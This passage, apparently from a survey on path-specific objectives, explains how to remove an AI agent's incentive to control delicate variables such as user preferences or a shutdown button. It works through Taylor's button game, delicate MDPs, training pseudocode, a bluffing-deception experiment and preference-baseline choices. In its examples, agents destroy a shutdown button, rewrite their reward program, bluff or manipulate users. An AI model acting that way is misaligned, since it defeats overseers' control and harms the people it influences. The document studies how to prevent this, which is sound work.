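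Taylor illustrates this with a game about a shutdown button. The agent has four actions, and its utility depends on whether the button goes down:

| Action | Does the button go down? | Utility if it stays up | Utility if it goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | no | 9 | 0 |

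An ordinary agent destroys the button, which earns 9. Taylor's agent treats the probability $p$ that the button goes down as fixed. Shutting down at once is then worth $10p$, and making ten paperclips is worth $10(1-p)$. One of these always beats the other two actions. If the agent always shut down, $p$ would be zero and making paperclips would score higher, while if it always made paperclips, $p$ would be one and shutting down would score higher. The only solution is to choose each of these two actions with probability $1/2$.

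The agent now has no reason to destroy the button, but its actual utility is always 0, because the button stays up if the agent shuts down, and goes down if the agent makes paperclips. The objective wrongly gives either action a score of 5 because it pairs each action with a button state drawn independently of that action.

A comment on the post describes another drawback, which is that the agent ignores evidence about the channel even when its own actions did not affect that evidence. In the comment's example, a fair coin is flipped before the agent acts, and the button goes down if and only if the coin lands heads. The agent can see the coin, and it earns a reward for making a paperclip if the button goes down or a staple if it stays up. It should therefore make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. But Taylor's formula samples the button's state independently of the coin, so the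 agent always makes whichever object has the larger reward.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor's post, proposes drawing the channel from a separate, fixed distribution over actions, given the evidence so far. This amounts to cutting the arrow from the action to the channel, which removes the circularity. Taylor objected that the fixed distribution may not resemble what the agent does. If the default is to act at random, and humans rarely press the button in response, the agent would be confident that nobody will press it and so would not check.

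A later comment described a loophole in formulas that condition on the button's state instead of setting it. An agent could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to go down whenever it loses, so that the button stays up only if it wins. The fixed distribution gives the button-up cases the same weight however unlikely a win is, so the scheme looks very profitable. Setting the button's state by intervention closes the loophole, because holding the button up has no effect on whether the agent wins.

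In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call Taylor's proposal "causal indifference" and classify it as a special case of a path-specific objective, in which the blocked path runs from the agent's first action to the human's shutdown instruction.

### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to agents that act over many steps. They divide the state of the environment into a robust part $S$, for which designers can write a reward, and a delicate part $Z$. Besides being easy to harm by deliberate influence, a delicate state is hard to write a reward for, and they give five reasons why this might be so:

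- Its values may have no defensible ranking, as with people's political views.
- A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to write it down correctly.
- The reward may be unenforceable. If $Z$ is the program that computes the reward, an agent can alter the program so that it no longer punishes the alteration.
- The law may forbid rewarding it. An agent that deliberately moves the market price of an asset may be committing market manipulation.
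- The designers may have decided to leave it to someone else, much as a judge applies the law without weighing the political consequences.

By contrast, a platform may know exactly how much to penalize a recommender for the bandwidth its videos use. Bandwidth can then be part of the robust state, and the recommender can control it freely.

Farquhar and colleagues call their model a delicate Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the agent observes the robust state $S_t$ and the delicate state $Z_t$ and chooses an action $A_t$. The next states, $S_{t+1}$ and $Z_{t+1}$, can each depend on all three. The reward can depend on the action and on both states before and after the action. In a recommender, $Z$ might be users' preferences and $S$ might include how often they visit.

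### Constructing the score

To score a candidate action $a$ at step $t$, the designer

1. assumes that some policy $\pi$, usually the one the agent is expected to follow, will choose all later actions;
2. picks a default action $\bar a$;
3. runs the model from the current state with $\bar a$ as the present action and records the delicate state at every later step, written $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$;
4. runs the model again with $a$ and the same noise, but inserts the recorded values of the delicate state at every step, and adds up the rewards.

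The total is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}}(\varepsilon),$$

the return that action $a$ would bring if the delicate state developed as it would have after the default action. Here $\varepsilon$ stands for the noise, and training maximizes the average over it. The formal definition of the path-specific objective also subtracts the return under the default action. This has no effect on which action is best, since it subtracts the same amount from every candidate.

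In the second run, the robust state still responds to the candidate action. If a post brings a user back to the site, the agent gets credit for clicks on the later visit, but only for those that a user with the recorded preferences would make.

From step $t$ onward, the construction cuts the arrows from each action to the next delicate state and from each robust state to the next delicate state. If it cut only the arrows from actions, a post could still change a user's preferences by increasing their visits, which are part of $S$. The present action could also influence preferences through later actions, since the policy chooses those based on states that the present action has affected. The designer therefore has to make the cuts at every future step.

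The arrows that lead out of the delicate state remain, so the agent still has reason to choose posts that suit the recorded preferences. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a similar method. The designer draws the model the agent plans with, finds every path to reward through the protected variables, and deletes or redirects arrows until no such path remains. In the extreme case, deleting all the rewards makes the agent indifferent to everything and therefore useless. The difficulty is choosing cuts that leave the agent able to do as much useful work as possible.

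### Why no control incentive remains

Farquhar and colleagues prove that their objective removes every instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. The proof takes four steps:

1. Assigning a policy to the later actions turns them into ordinary variables, so the model has only one decision, $A_t$. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues on control incentives therefore applies.
2. The score of each action equals, apart from the subtracted constant, the ordinary return of that action in the model with the arrows cut. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective is thus an ordinary return-maximizing agent in the cut model, and its incentives can be read off the cut graph.
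3. In the original graph, only three things affect the next delicate state: the current action, the current robust state and the current delicate state. Any path from $A_t$ to the delicate state must therefore first reach it through an arrow from an action or from a robust state. The construction has cut all of those arrows, so no such path exists.
4. A control incentive on $Z$ requires a directed path from the decision through $Z$ to a reward. Since no path reaches $Z$, there is no incentive.

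This holds for any numbers in the model and for any default action, as long as the inserted values do not depend on the candidate action, even indirectly.

The theorem applies to the cut model, but the agent acts in a world where the removed causal links still exist, so its actions can still affect the delicate state as a side effect. Removing the incentive is enough for safety only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it.

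### The training loop

A designer who has a simulator of the environment can train an agent on this objective as follows. The functions `f_S` and `f_Z` compute the next robust and delicate states, `r` computes the reward, and `b` is a default policy that the designer trusts.

```
start with any policy π
repeat until π stops improving:
    take a current state (s, z)
    draw the noise ε[0], ..., ε[T-1] for the next T steps

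    # Default run: record the delicate state
    sd[0] = s;  zd[0] = z
    for k = 0 to T-1:
        act = b(sd[k], zd[k])
        sd[k+1] = f_S(sd[k], zd[k], act, ε[k])
        zd[k+1] = f_Z(sd[k], zd[k], act, ε[k])

    # Scoring runs: insert the recorded delicate state
    for each candidate action a:
        x[0] = s;  score[a] = 0
        for k = 0 to T-1:
            act = a if k = 0, otherwise π(x[k], zd[k])
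            x[k+1] = f_S(x[k], zd[k], act, ε[k])
            score[a] += r(x[k], zd[k], act, x[k+1], zd[k+1])

    adjust π to make high-scoring actions more likely in (s, z)
```

Only the default run calls the function `f_Z`, so a candidate action cannot alter the delicate state that the scoring runs use. An ordinary training loop would also call `f_Z` in the scoring runs.

In the formal definition, the default run uses the default action once and then follows $\pi$. The loop above instead follows the default policy throughout, which Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled choice. This keeps the recorded values fixed as $\pi$ improves, which the standard proofs that reinforcement learning converges require. It also avoids the circularity in Taylor's version, but has the mismatch that Taylor objected to. Designers without a good simulator can use cruder defaults, such as freezing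 the delicate state at its current value. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, the extra computation lengthened training by less than 15%.

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) used a simpler training procedure. They deleted the unwanted arrow, gave the variable it pointed to a fixed distribution or policy that did not need the missing input, and trained the agent in the edited model. In their first game, a defender is strong 90% of the time. Its opponent cannot observe its strength and sees only whether it stands its ground or retreats. The defender earns 2 for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its type, which for a weak defender is to retreat.

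Without the edit, a weak defender learned to bluff by not retreating. The opponent mistook it for a strong one and did not attack, so the defender earned 2 points. An honest retreat would have led to an attack and earned only 1. Cutting the arrow from the defender's action to the opponent's decision meant that bluffing could no longer gain the 2 points, so the weak defender retreated.

In the second game, the agent knew a number that another player had to guess, and it could earn points only through that player's guess. Usually it earned points when the guess was right, so honest reports would have served both players. With the arrow cut, every policy scored the same and the agent learned nothing, because a path-specific objective removes the reward for all influence along the blocked path, including helpful influence. An agent trained with a rival method, which rejected only deceptive policies,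 learned to report the number honestly.

### Learning from experiments without a simulator

When the agent acts only once, a designer can estimate the score from experiments on real users, provided that no hidden factor links the delicate state to the outcome. *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find the best action with as few trials as possible. The score is the first term of the natural direct effect, estimated from outcomes under the candidate action and the distribution of the intermediate variable under the reference action. The algorithm chooses which action to try next, and stops when the chance of naming the wrong one as best is below a preset limit. The paper tests the algorithm on data from iPinYou, an advertising platform.

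This search is harder than an ordinary comparison of click rates. Suppose half of users would hold some opinion by default, but only one in a hundred still holds it after seeing a certain post. Half of the weight in that post's score is then on the click rate among users who still hold the opinion, and the platform has to show the post to a great many people to estimate that rate. Posts that change opinions the most therefore need the most trials to score. Trials of the reference action help with every candidate, because all of the scores use the distribution of opinions that follows that action.

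### Hypothetical clicks

In the click example, the construction gives the diagram that Carey draws for a redesigned recommender. The utility node is now "hypothetical clicks" by a user who has seen inert posts, and the arrows are these:

- posts to show → hypothetical clicks
- posts to show → influenced opinions
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- original opinions → counterfactual opinions
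- inert posts → counterfactual opinions
- counterfactual opinions → hypothetical clicks

The inert posts are the default action, and the counterfactual opinions are the delicate state that would result from it. No arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the utility.

The agent in this diagram gets no reward for keeping opinions as they are. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) contrasts this with impact measures, which penalize an agent for making preferences differ from what they would otherwise have been. It summarizes impact measures as "(Try to) avoid change" and path-specific objectives as "Don't try to change". An agent under an impact measure still has a reason to control the user's preferences, because keeping them close to that baseline reduces its penalty.

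An example with several posts shows how much the redesign can change an agent's choice. A recommender shows a user up to five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user clicks on any cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability 0.4, but clicking it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

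With five cat posts, the expected number of clicks is

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97.$$

With five panda posts, the user leaves at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise clicks on all five, so the expected number of clicks is $0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$. One cat post followed by four panda posts gives $0.5 \times (1 + 0.4 \times 4) = 1.3$. An agent that maximizes clicks therefore shows pandas from the start.

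Now treat the user's opinion of pandas as delicate and hold it at its original value. Each panda post then has a click probability of 0.4, including the later ones, and the score of five panda posts is

$$0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66.$$

The score of the cat posts is still 0.97, so the agent switches to cats.

| | Actual expected clicks | Clicks with opinions held fixed |
|---|---|---|
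| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.0 | 0.66 |

The robust state includes whether the user is still on the site, and the scoring run recomputes it. In reality, 40% of users would stay for all five panda posts. In the scoring run, only about 1% would click on all five, because users who never come to love pandas keep leaving. The platform gives up about one click per user, more than half of what it could have received. This loss is intended, because the extra clicks would all have come from changing what users liked.

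### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a very small environment where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can barge the person into the river, which gives no reward in itself but clears the way. The delicate state is the person's position, either on the path or in the river. For comparison, the designers also have a true score, hidden from all the agents, that subtracts 11 for barging.

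The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person will stay where they are now. While the person is on the path, the short way achieves nothing in the scoring run, even if the agent barges, so the agent takes the long way.

| Agent | What it does | Return | Designers' true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
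| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | usually takes the long way, but takes the short way if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The reward leaves out something the designers care about, so the path-specific agents' low return does not mean they failed. In an environment this simple, the designers could have added a penalty for barging to the reward, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody knows what that penalty should be.

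Taking the long way immediately and barging before taking it both total 1 in the scoring run, because delay doesn't reduce the reward. Removing the incentive to barge doesn't penalize barging, so an agent that broke the tie in favor of barging would push someone into the river for no gain. Discounting later rewards even slightly would make taking the long way immediately strictly better.

The third agent shows how a path-specific agent responds when the delicate state changes for reasons other than its own plans. Its random action is occasionally a barge. At the next step, it observes that the person is in the river and scores its actions with the position held there. The short way is now worth 10, so the agent takes it. Its return and true score differ by 0.53, and at 11 points per barge, that is about one barge in every twenty runs. An agent that never took the short way would have had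 the same accidents but a lower true score, because nothing would have offset them.

The agent can respond in this way because the construction cuts only arrows that lead into the delicate state from present and future actions and robust states. The agent still observes the current delicate state, and each scoring run starts from it. If a user took up cycling, a recommender trained this way would show more posts about cycling, whether the interest came from a friend or from an earlier post. Starting from what the agent has observed also deals with the coin in the objection to Taylor's formula. The agent has seen the coin, so in the default run the button goes down after heads and stays up after tails, and the agent makes the right object each time.

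## Choosing the baseline for unmanipulated preferences

A path-specific objective scores each action against preferences that the action did not produce, so the designer has to decide which preferences to use. The natural choice is the user's unmanipulated preferences. Friends, news, advertising and age change what people want whether or not they use a recommender, so "unmanipulated" can only mean free of some particular influence. To work out what a user would want without that influence, the designer has to assume what would have happened instead.

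In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define a policy as influencing a person if it changes the probabilities of the preferences they will have over time, compared with a system that always does nothing. They call the way preferences develop under such a system "natural", but it need not be good, since a person can become a conspiracy theorist even without being influenced by a feed.

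### Three ways to fill in the delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the value $\bar z_{t+n}$ that the scoring run inserts for the delicate state $n$ steps after the present time $t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{policy baseline:}\quad & \bar z_{t+n} \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t, z_t)\\
\text{state baseline:}\quad & \bar z_{t+n} \sim \hat p(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t, z_t)\\
\text{fixed state:}\quad & \bar z_{t+n} = z_t
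\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sim$ means "drawn from", and $s_t$ and $z_t$ are the present robust and delicate states.

The policy baseline is the default run of the training loop, in which a trusted policy $\bar\pi$ chooses every action. It requires a policy worth trusting and a simulator that predicts how users respond to it. If the simulator underestimates how quickly people tire of politics, the agent will choose posts for users who are more political than the real ones would have been. The baseline also treats any effect $\bar\pi$ has on users as natural. If $\bar\pi$ is last year's recommender and it made people angrier, the agent will look for posts that suit angry people.

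The state baseline replaces the simulation with a rule $\hat p$ for how the delicate state usually develops. The designer needs to know the typical changes, but not which posts cause them. In their recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues assumed that each user's preference for their favorite type of article grows slightly at every step. For real users, the rule would have to come from data, and the people whose preferences a platform can track are mostly its own users. A rule fitted to their histories would treat the effects of the existing feed as part of how preferences normally develop.

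Freezing the delicate state requires only measuring it, and works if the state would have changed little over the agent's planning period. Everitt and colleagues use this kind of baseline in their frozen model of user preferences. A frozen baseline becomes inaccurate when preferences would have changed anyway. For example, an agent that plans a year of posts for an expectant parent would get no credit for anticipating an interest in babies. The formula above freezes the present value, but in the recommender simulation Farquhar and colleagues froze preferences at their values from the start of training. These two versions can behave very differently over many decisions.

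### Two requirements on the inserted value

Whichever baseline the designer chooses, removing the control incentive requires that the inserted preference values not depend on the action being scored. A platform could easily break this rule by accident if it surveyed users every Sunday about what they want to see and used the answers to score the posts it showed during the preceding week. Monday's posts would affect Sunday's answers, so a causal path would lead from the posts through the users' preferences to the score, and the agent could gain by changing what people will say. Using answers from the Sunday before the posts were shown would remove this path.

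Training is guaranteed to converge only if the inserted values are also independent of the policy being trained. Farquhar and colleagues point to an existing method, decoupled approval, that uses the agent's own policy as the default. The agent receives feedback on a different action from the one it took. The action it took cannot affect that feedback, so the method meets the first requirement. A recommender built this way would not be rewarded for any single act of persuasion, but if training made its policy as a whole more political, the default would become more political too.

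### Preferences as changing reward functions

To compare possible baselines, Carroll and colleagues use a model in which a person's reward function can change. They write $\theta$ for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person rates what the agent does. When the agent takes action $a_t$ and the outside world moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the person rates that step as $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The agent's actions can change both the outside world and $\theta$.

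A single step can thus have several ratings, and someone has to decide which one counts. Including $\theta$ in the description of the state doesn't settle the matter, since the designer must still choose which $\theta$ judges each step. Four of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues consider are:

| Preferences used for scoring | Expected value to maximize |
|---|---|
| Current | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big]$ |
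| Initial | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big]$ |
| Naturally evolving | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big]$ |
| Privileged | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big]$ |

The policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ always does nothing, and $\theta^*$ is a cognitive state that the designer has picked as the right one.

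An ordinary recommender that maximizes clicks over many steps scores by current preferences, because each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment. Scoring by initial preferences corresponds to freezing the delicate state at the start. Scoring by naturally evolving preferences resembles using a policy baseline where the trusted policy is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues place Farquhar and colleagues' proposal in this last category.

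However, the two are not quite the same, because in Carroll and colleagues' formula the person's actual preferences still affect the outside world. In the panda example, let each post shown be worth its click probability under the user's original opinions, 0.4 for pandas and 0.5 for cats. With five panda posts, the user sees the first and, with probability 0.4, becomes a panda lover who stays for the other four. The total is $0.4 \times (1 + 0.4 \times 4) = 1.04$, which beats the 0.97 for five cat posts. The agent still prefers pandas because users who come to love them stay to see more posts. The path-specific objective gives the panda posts only 0.66, because nobody in its scoring run comes to love pandas.

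### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Bob's ratings of the two actions depend on which views he holds:

| | Original Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
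| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original views and the interaction lasts three steps. If the agent is scored by Bob's current preferences at each step, doing nothing throughout earns 30. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 at the first step, while he holds his original views, and 100 at each of the next two, after he has been influenced. The total is 100, so the agent converts him. If the agent is scored by his initial preferences, the same plan earns −300, so it leaves him alone. Scoring by his naturally evolving preferences gives the same result, because Bob would have kept his original views if the agent had done nothing.

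The argument that the agent is right to convert Bob because he ends up happier by his own account assumes that a point from the influenced Bob is worth the same as a point from the original one. Carroll and colleagues give a second example in which this assumption leads to an odd result. A person rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they rate them at 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer doing nothing by 5 points. But over two steps, doing nothing earns 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The agent therefore exerts an influence that neither version wants, because the influenced version rates both actions higher.

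Using Bob's initial preferences as the baseline protects him only if he starts out with views worth protecting. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his preferences, three steps of conspiracy theories score 300 and three steps of doing nothing score −300, so the agent keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If Bob recovered by chance and now objected, the agent would convert him again, because the recovered Bob's ratings don't count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, since Bob would ask for the same content if he were still influenced. They describe a similar risk for a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a client who initially approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if he would have questioned them later.

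The natural baseline does better here if the designer computes it once, at the start. If the agent had done nothing, Bob would have been influenced at the first step and recovered at the other two. The best plan is therefore to show him conspiracy theories once, for 100 points, and then do nothing, for 10 points at each remaining step.

A designer could also privilege the original Bob's preferences, but this works only because the designer has already decided who is right. Carroll and colleagues use a second example with exactly the same ratings to show that the ratings alone cannot settle this question. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired, but once energized, she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people who would side with the original Bob would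 also side with the energized Diana, but any objective that depends only on the ratings must treat the two cases alike.

### Derek the poet

Another example, adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, has the opposite lesson. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would hate it and rate each further step of that life at −10.

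An agent that scores by Derek's initial preferences keeps encouraging him to write poetry, because that is what he wanted at the start. Over a hundred steps as a poet, the ratings he gives at the time add up to −1,000. An agent that scores by his naturally evolving preferences makes the same choice. Without the assistant, Derek would never have written a poem or lost his ambition, so in this baseline he still wants to be a poet. An agent that scores by his current preferences at each step predicts that he would be unhappy and doesn't encourage him.

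The agent that serves Derek's original ambition would get the same score if he loved being a poet, so it has no instrumental control incentive on his preferences. His preferences change as a side effect of giving him what he used to want. Carroll and colleagues still say there is an "incentive for influence" here, because they use the term whenever every optimal policy changes the person's preferences, whether or not the agent benefits from the change.

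The same problem arises with clickbait. In Carroll and colleagues' version, clickbait brings in more clicks at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. Because the disillusionment is part of $\theta$, an agent that uses initial or naturally evolving preferences ignores it when scoring, and keeps serving clickbait to a user who no longer trusts the feed. An agent that plans over several steps and scores by current preferences has an incentive to stop.

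Using current preferences as the baseline therefore gives a good result for Derek and a bad one for Bob, and using original preferences does the reverse. Stricter objectives, which forbid any influence or require every version of the person to approve of it, avoid both mistakes by having the agent do nothing.

### What counts as doing nothing

A robot that can stand still has an obvious way to do nothing, but a feed has to put something at the top of the page. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice because a site ranked by upvotes would probably show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

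Researchers who study whether platforms amplify certain content also have to choose a baseline. They most often compare a platform's algorithm with a feed that shows the newest posts first, but some use a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. Farquhar and colleagues used random recommendations as the trusted policy in their simulation. Even random posts changed users' preferences there, because users became more interested in whatever they saw.

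The choice of baseline can decide which posts the agent shows. Suppose users click on a cooking post with probability 0.5, whatever they have seen over the past month. They click on a political post with probability 0.3 after a month without the platform, 0.4 after a month of random posts, and 0.6 after a month of the newest posts from the accounts they follow, many of which are political. An agent whose baseline is the newest-first feed shows political posts, while an agent with either of the other baselines shows cooking posts. None of these agents has an incentive to make users more political, but the first serves tastes that the newest-first feed would have created, and its designers may not have meant to endorse those tastes.

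A chat assistant could refuse to answer, give the answer an older model would have given, or list facts without a recommendation, but none of these is neutral. Someone who asks whether to see a doctor about a symptom and gets no reply may conclude that it isn't serious. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant does nothing, it follows her earlier request over her later one.

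Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice but still find the idea useful for analysis. They advise designers to be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. Platforms could also score posts against several defaults and look for those that do well under all of them. In the invented example, no post would come first under all three defaults, but the designers would at least learn that the choice of default matters.

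### Lessons from impact measures

Impact measures, which penalize change instead of removing the incentive for it, also need a baseline. Researchers including Victoria Krakovna and colleagues have studied three common ones, and each creates its own problem:

- **Starting state.** The baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The agent pays a penalty for every change since then, including changes that other people make, so it has a reason to stop them.
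- **Inaction.** The baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt can then lower its penalty by putting the vase back, because without the agent the vase would have broken.
- **Stepwise inaction.** The baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until now and then stopped. The agent has no reason to undo a rescue that already forms part of the baseline. But if it puts a vase on the belt, and the vase breaks a few steps later, the breakage is part of the baseline by the time it happens. To catch such delayed effects, the designer has to simulate the consequences of each action well into the future.

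Freezing preferences at the start corresponds to the starting-state baseline. Running a default policy from the start without ever resetting it corresponds to the inaction baseline. Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline restarts from the current state at each decision, so it corresponds to stepwise inaction.

The incentives to interfere and to undo do not carry over, because a path-specific objective does not reward keeping preferences close to the baseline. But under stepwise inaction, any change the agent has already made to a user still becomes part of the next baseline, however it came about.

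### How often to recompute the baseline

Small changes can therefore add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feed shows one article about running each day to a user who wants to run 20 kilometers a week. People are most likely to click on an article about running 10 kilometers a week more than their current goal, and seeing an article moves their goal a tenth of the way towards the distance it describes. The default is to show a recipe, which doesn't affect the goal.

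If the platform recomputes the baseline every day, the agent scores articles against the user's present goal. On the first day, it shows an article about running 30 kilometers a week, which raises the goal to 21. On the second day, the best article is about 31 kilometers, and the goal rises to 22. If the baseline stays fixed at 20 kilometers, the agent shows the 30-kilometer article every day, and the goal approaches 30 but never passes it. Recomputing every 30 days gives a result in between:

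| Days of articles | Goal, recomputed daily | Goal, recomputed every 30 days | Goal, fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 10 | 30 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| 30 | 50 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 90 | 110 | 48.7 | 30 |

If the baseline is recomputed daily, the user's goal after three months is 110 kilometers a week, enough to injure most people. The agent never had an incentive to raise the goal, because the best article gets the same number of clicks whatever the goal is. Each day's article moves the goal only one kilometer from that day's baseline, so a designer who checked only the daily change would see nothing alarming.

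Bob's case is the simplest example of the same problem. If an agent recomputes his natural preferences from his present state at each step, Bob never recovers once he has been influenced. One step of inaction would be enough for him to recover, but the agent always evaluates the next step using his influenced preferences, so it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues find this for every planning horizon.

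Fixing the baseline at the start limits the drift, but the agent then ignores preference changes it didn't cause. Suppose the runner injures a knee and, on a doctor's advice, wants to stop running. The agent that recomputes the baseline daily shows an article about running 10 kilometers a week. The agent with the fixed baseline still shows the one about 30, even though the runner is no longer most likely to click on it. After ten days, these articles have pulled the runner's goal back to 19.5 kilometers a week, almost where it began, and largely undone the doctor's advice, so the agent has caused lock-in even though it had no incentive to.

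In principle, the designer could fix the starting point and still let the baseline change for outside reasons, by simulating the user's whole history with recipes in place of articles about running. The simulated user would hear the same news and meet the same friends, and would have the same bad knee if the cause had nothing to do with the articles. But if the real user's knee gave out because of the extra running, the simulated user would still be healthy, and the agent would choose articles for a healthy runner. The longer the history, the less the simulated user resembles the real one. An earlier method moved recommenders between separate groups of users, and Farquhar and colleagues blame this kind of divergence for its poor performance over many steps.

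## Deciding which causal paths count as legitimate influence

After choosing a baseline, designers must also decide which paths to cut. The mathematics does not restrict this choice. A designer could approve every path, which leaves the ordinary objective unchanged, or cut so many that the agent has no reason to do anything. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision, and they offer no procedure for making it.

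### From reasons for caution to arrows

Their five reasons for not writing a reward for part of the world sometimes help, because the reason that applies can determine which arrows to cut.

The clearest case is a reward that designers cannot enforce, such as one computed by a program the agent could rewrite. The designers want the agent to gain nothing from changing the program, so they cut every path through it. The case is nearly as clear when two systems have separate roles. Suppose a second system uses an agent's performance score to decide which tasks to give it. The agent's job is to do the tasks, and the score is for the second system to use, so the designers cut the paths through the score.

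Legal bans are harder to express as causal paths. Every large purchase by a trading agent moves the price a little. A path-specific objective can deny the agent any reward for those movements, but the purchases still cause them. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), market manipulation requires intent under US law but not under UK law. An agent that moves the price only as a side effect might therefore face less legal risk in the United States than in the United Kingdom.

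The other two reasons, vagueness and the lack of a ranking, apply to many mental states. A tutoring company may be sure that curious pupils are better off than bored ones, yet not trust anyone to write a formula for curiosity. Political views may have no defensible ranking. These reasons do not by themselves mean that designers should cut every path through such states. People who refuse to rank political views can still think it better to change someone's mind with an accurate report than with a flood of insults. A causal diagram with a single arrow from posts to opinions does not distinguish between these two methods.

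### Splitting a belief into evidence and fear

Suppose an assistant earns a point whenever a smoker signs up for a course on quitting. It can send a page of plain, accurate figures about lung cancer, or a photograph of a diseased lung with an accurate one-line caption. If the causal diagram has one node for the smoker's belief about the risk, the arrow from the message to that node represents the effects of both evidence and fear. Cutting the arrow to stop rewarding the assistant for frightening people also removes its reward for informing them.

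The designer can replace the belief with two nodes, "evidence understood" and "emotion aroused". The graph then has these arrows:

- message → evidence understood
- message → emotion aroused
- evidence understood → emotion aroused
- evidence understood → sign-up
- emotion aroused → sign-up

The third arrow is there because someone who understands a serious risk has a reason to be afraid.

With invented numbers, let a smoker who neither understands the risk nor fears it sign up with probability 0.1. Understanding adds 0.2, and fear adds another 0.2. Without a message, nobody understands or is afraid. The figures bring 60% of smokers to understand the risk, and half of those become afraid as a result. The photograph brings only 20% to understand, but it frightens 90%. The score of each message depends on what the designer approves:

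| Approved routes to a sign-up | Figures | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Understanding, and fear that comes from understanding | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Understanding only | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Neither understanding nor fear | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An ordinary agent sends the photograph. If the designer cuts only the arrow from message to emotion, the agent gets no credit for the fear the photograph arouses directly, so it sends the figures instead. The figures keep their full score because all the fear they cause comes from understanding. If the designer treats both nodes as delicate, the two messages score the same and the agent has no reason to inform anyone.

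Approving influence through understanding but excluding all influence through fear also leads the agent to the figures. But understanding would then be a recanting witness, because it would affect sign-ups directly along an approved path and through fear along an excluded one. Experiments could identify the score only in special cases such as this additive example. Allowing the fear that comes from understanding avoids this problem.

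The split is useful only if someone can measure the two nodes separately. A quiz could test whether smokers remember the figures, but a question such as "How dangerous is smoking?" measures fear as well as knowledge. If the designer used answers to that question to measure understanding, the photograph would raise the ratings by frightening people, and the agent would get credit that the split was supposed to deny it. Carroll and colleagues describe the same difficulty for methods that learn what people want from their feedback. The feedback mixes preferences with beliefs, moods, biases and passing states such as hunger, and current methods do not separate them. Carroll and colleagues think any attempt to do so would involve judgments about what ought to count.

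There may be no fact about where to divide the belief. Some philosophers reject a sharp separation of reason from emotion, and one might say that a smoker who can recite the figures without alarm has not really understood them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that an AI system may represent people in terms that do not match human categories such as "belief" and "preference". Its planning might then not look like planning to change a belief, even if it results in changing one.

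### Bypassing reason

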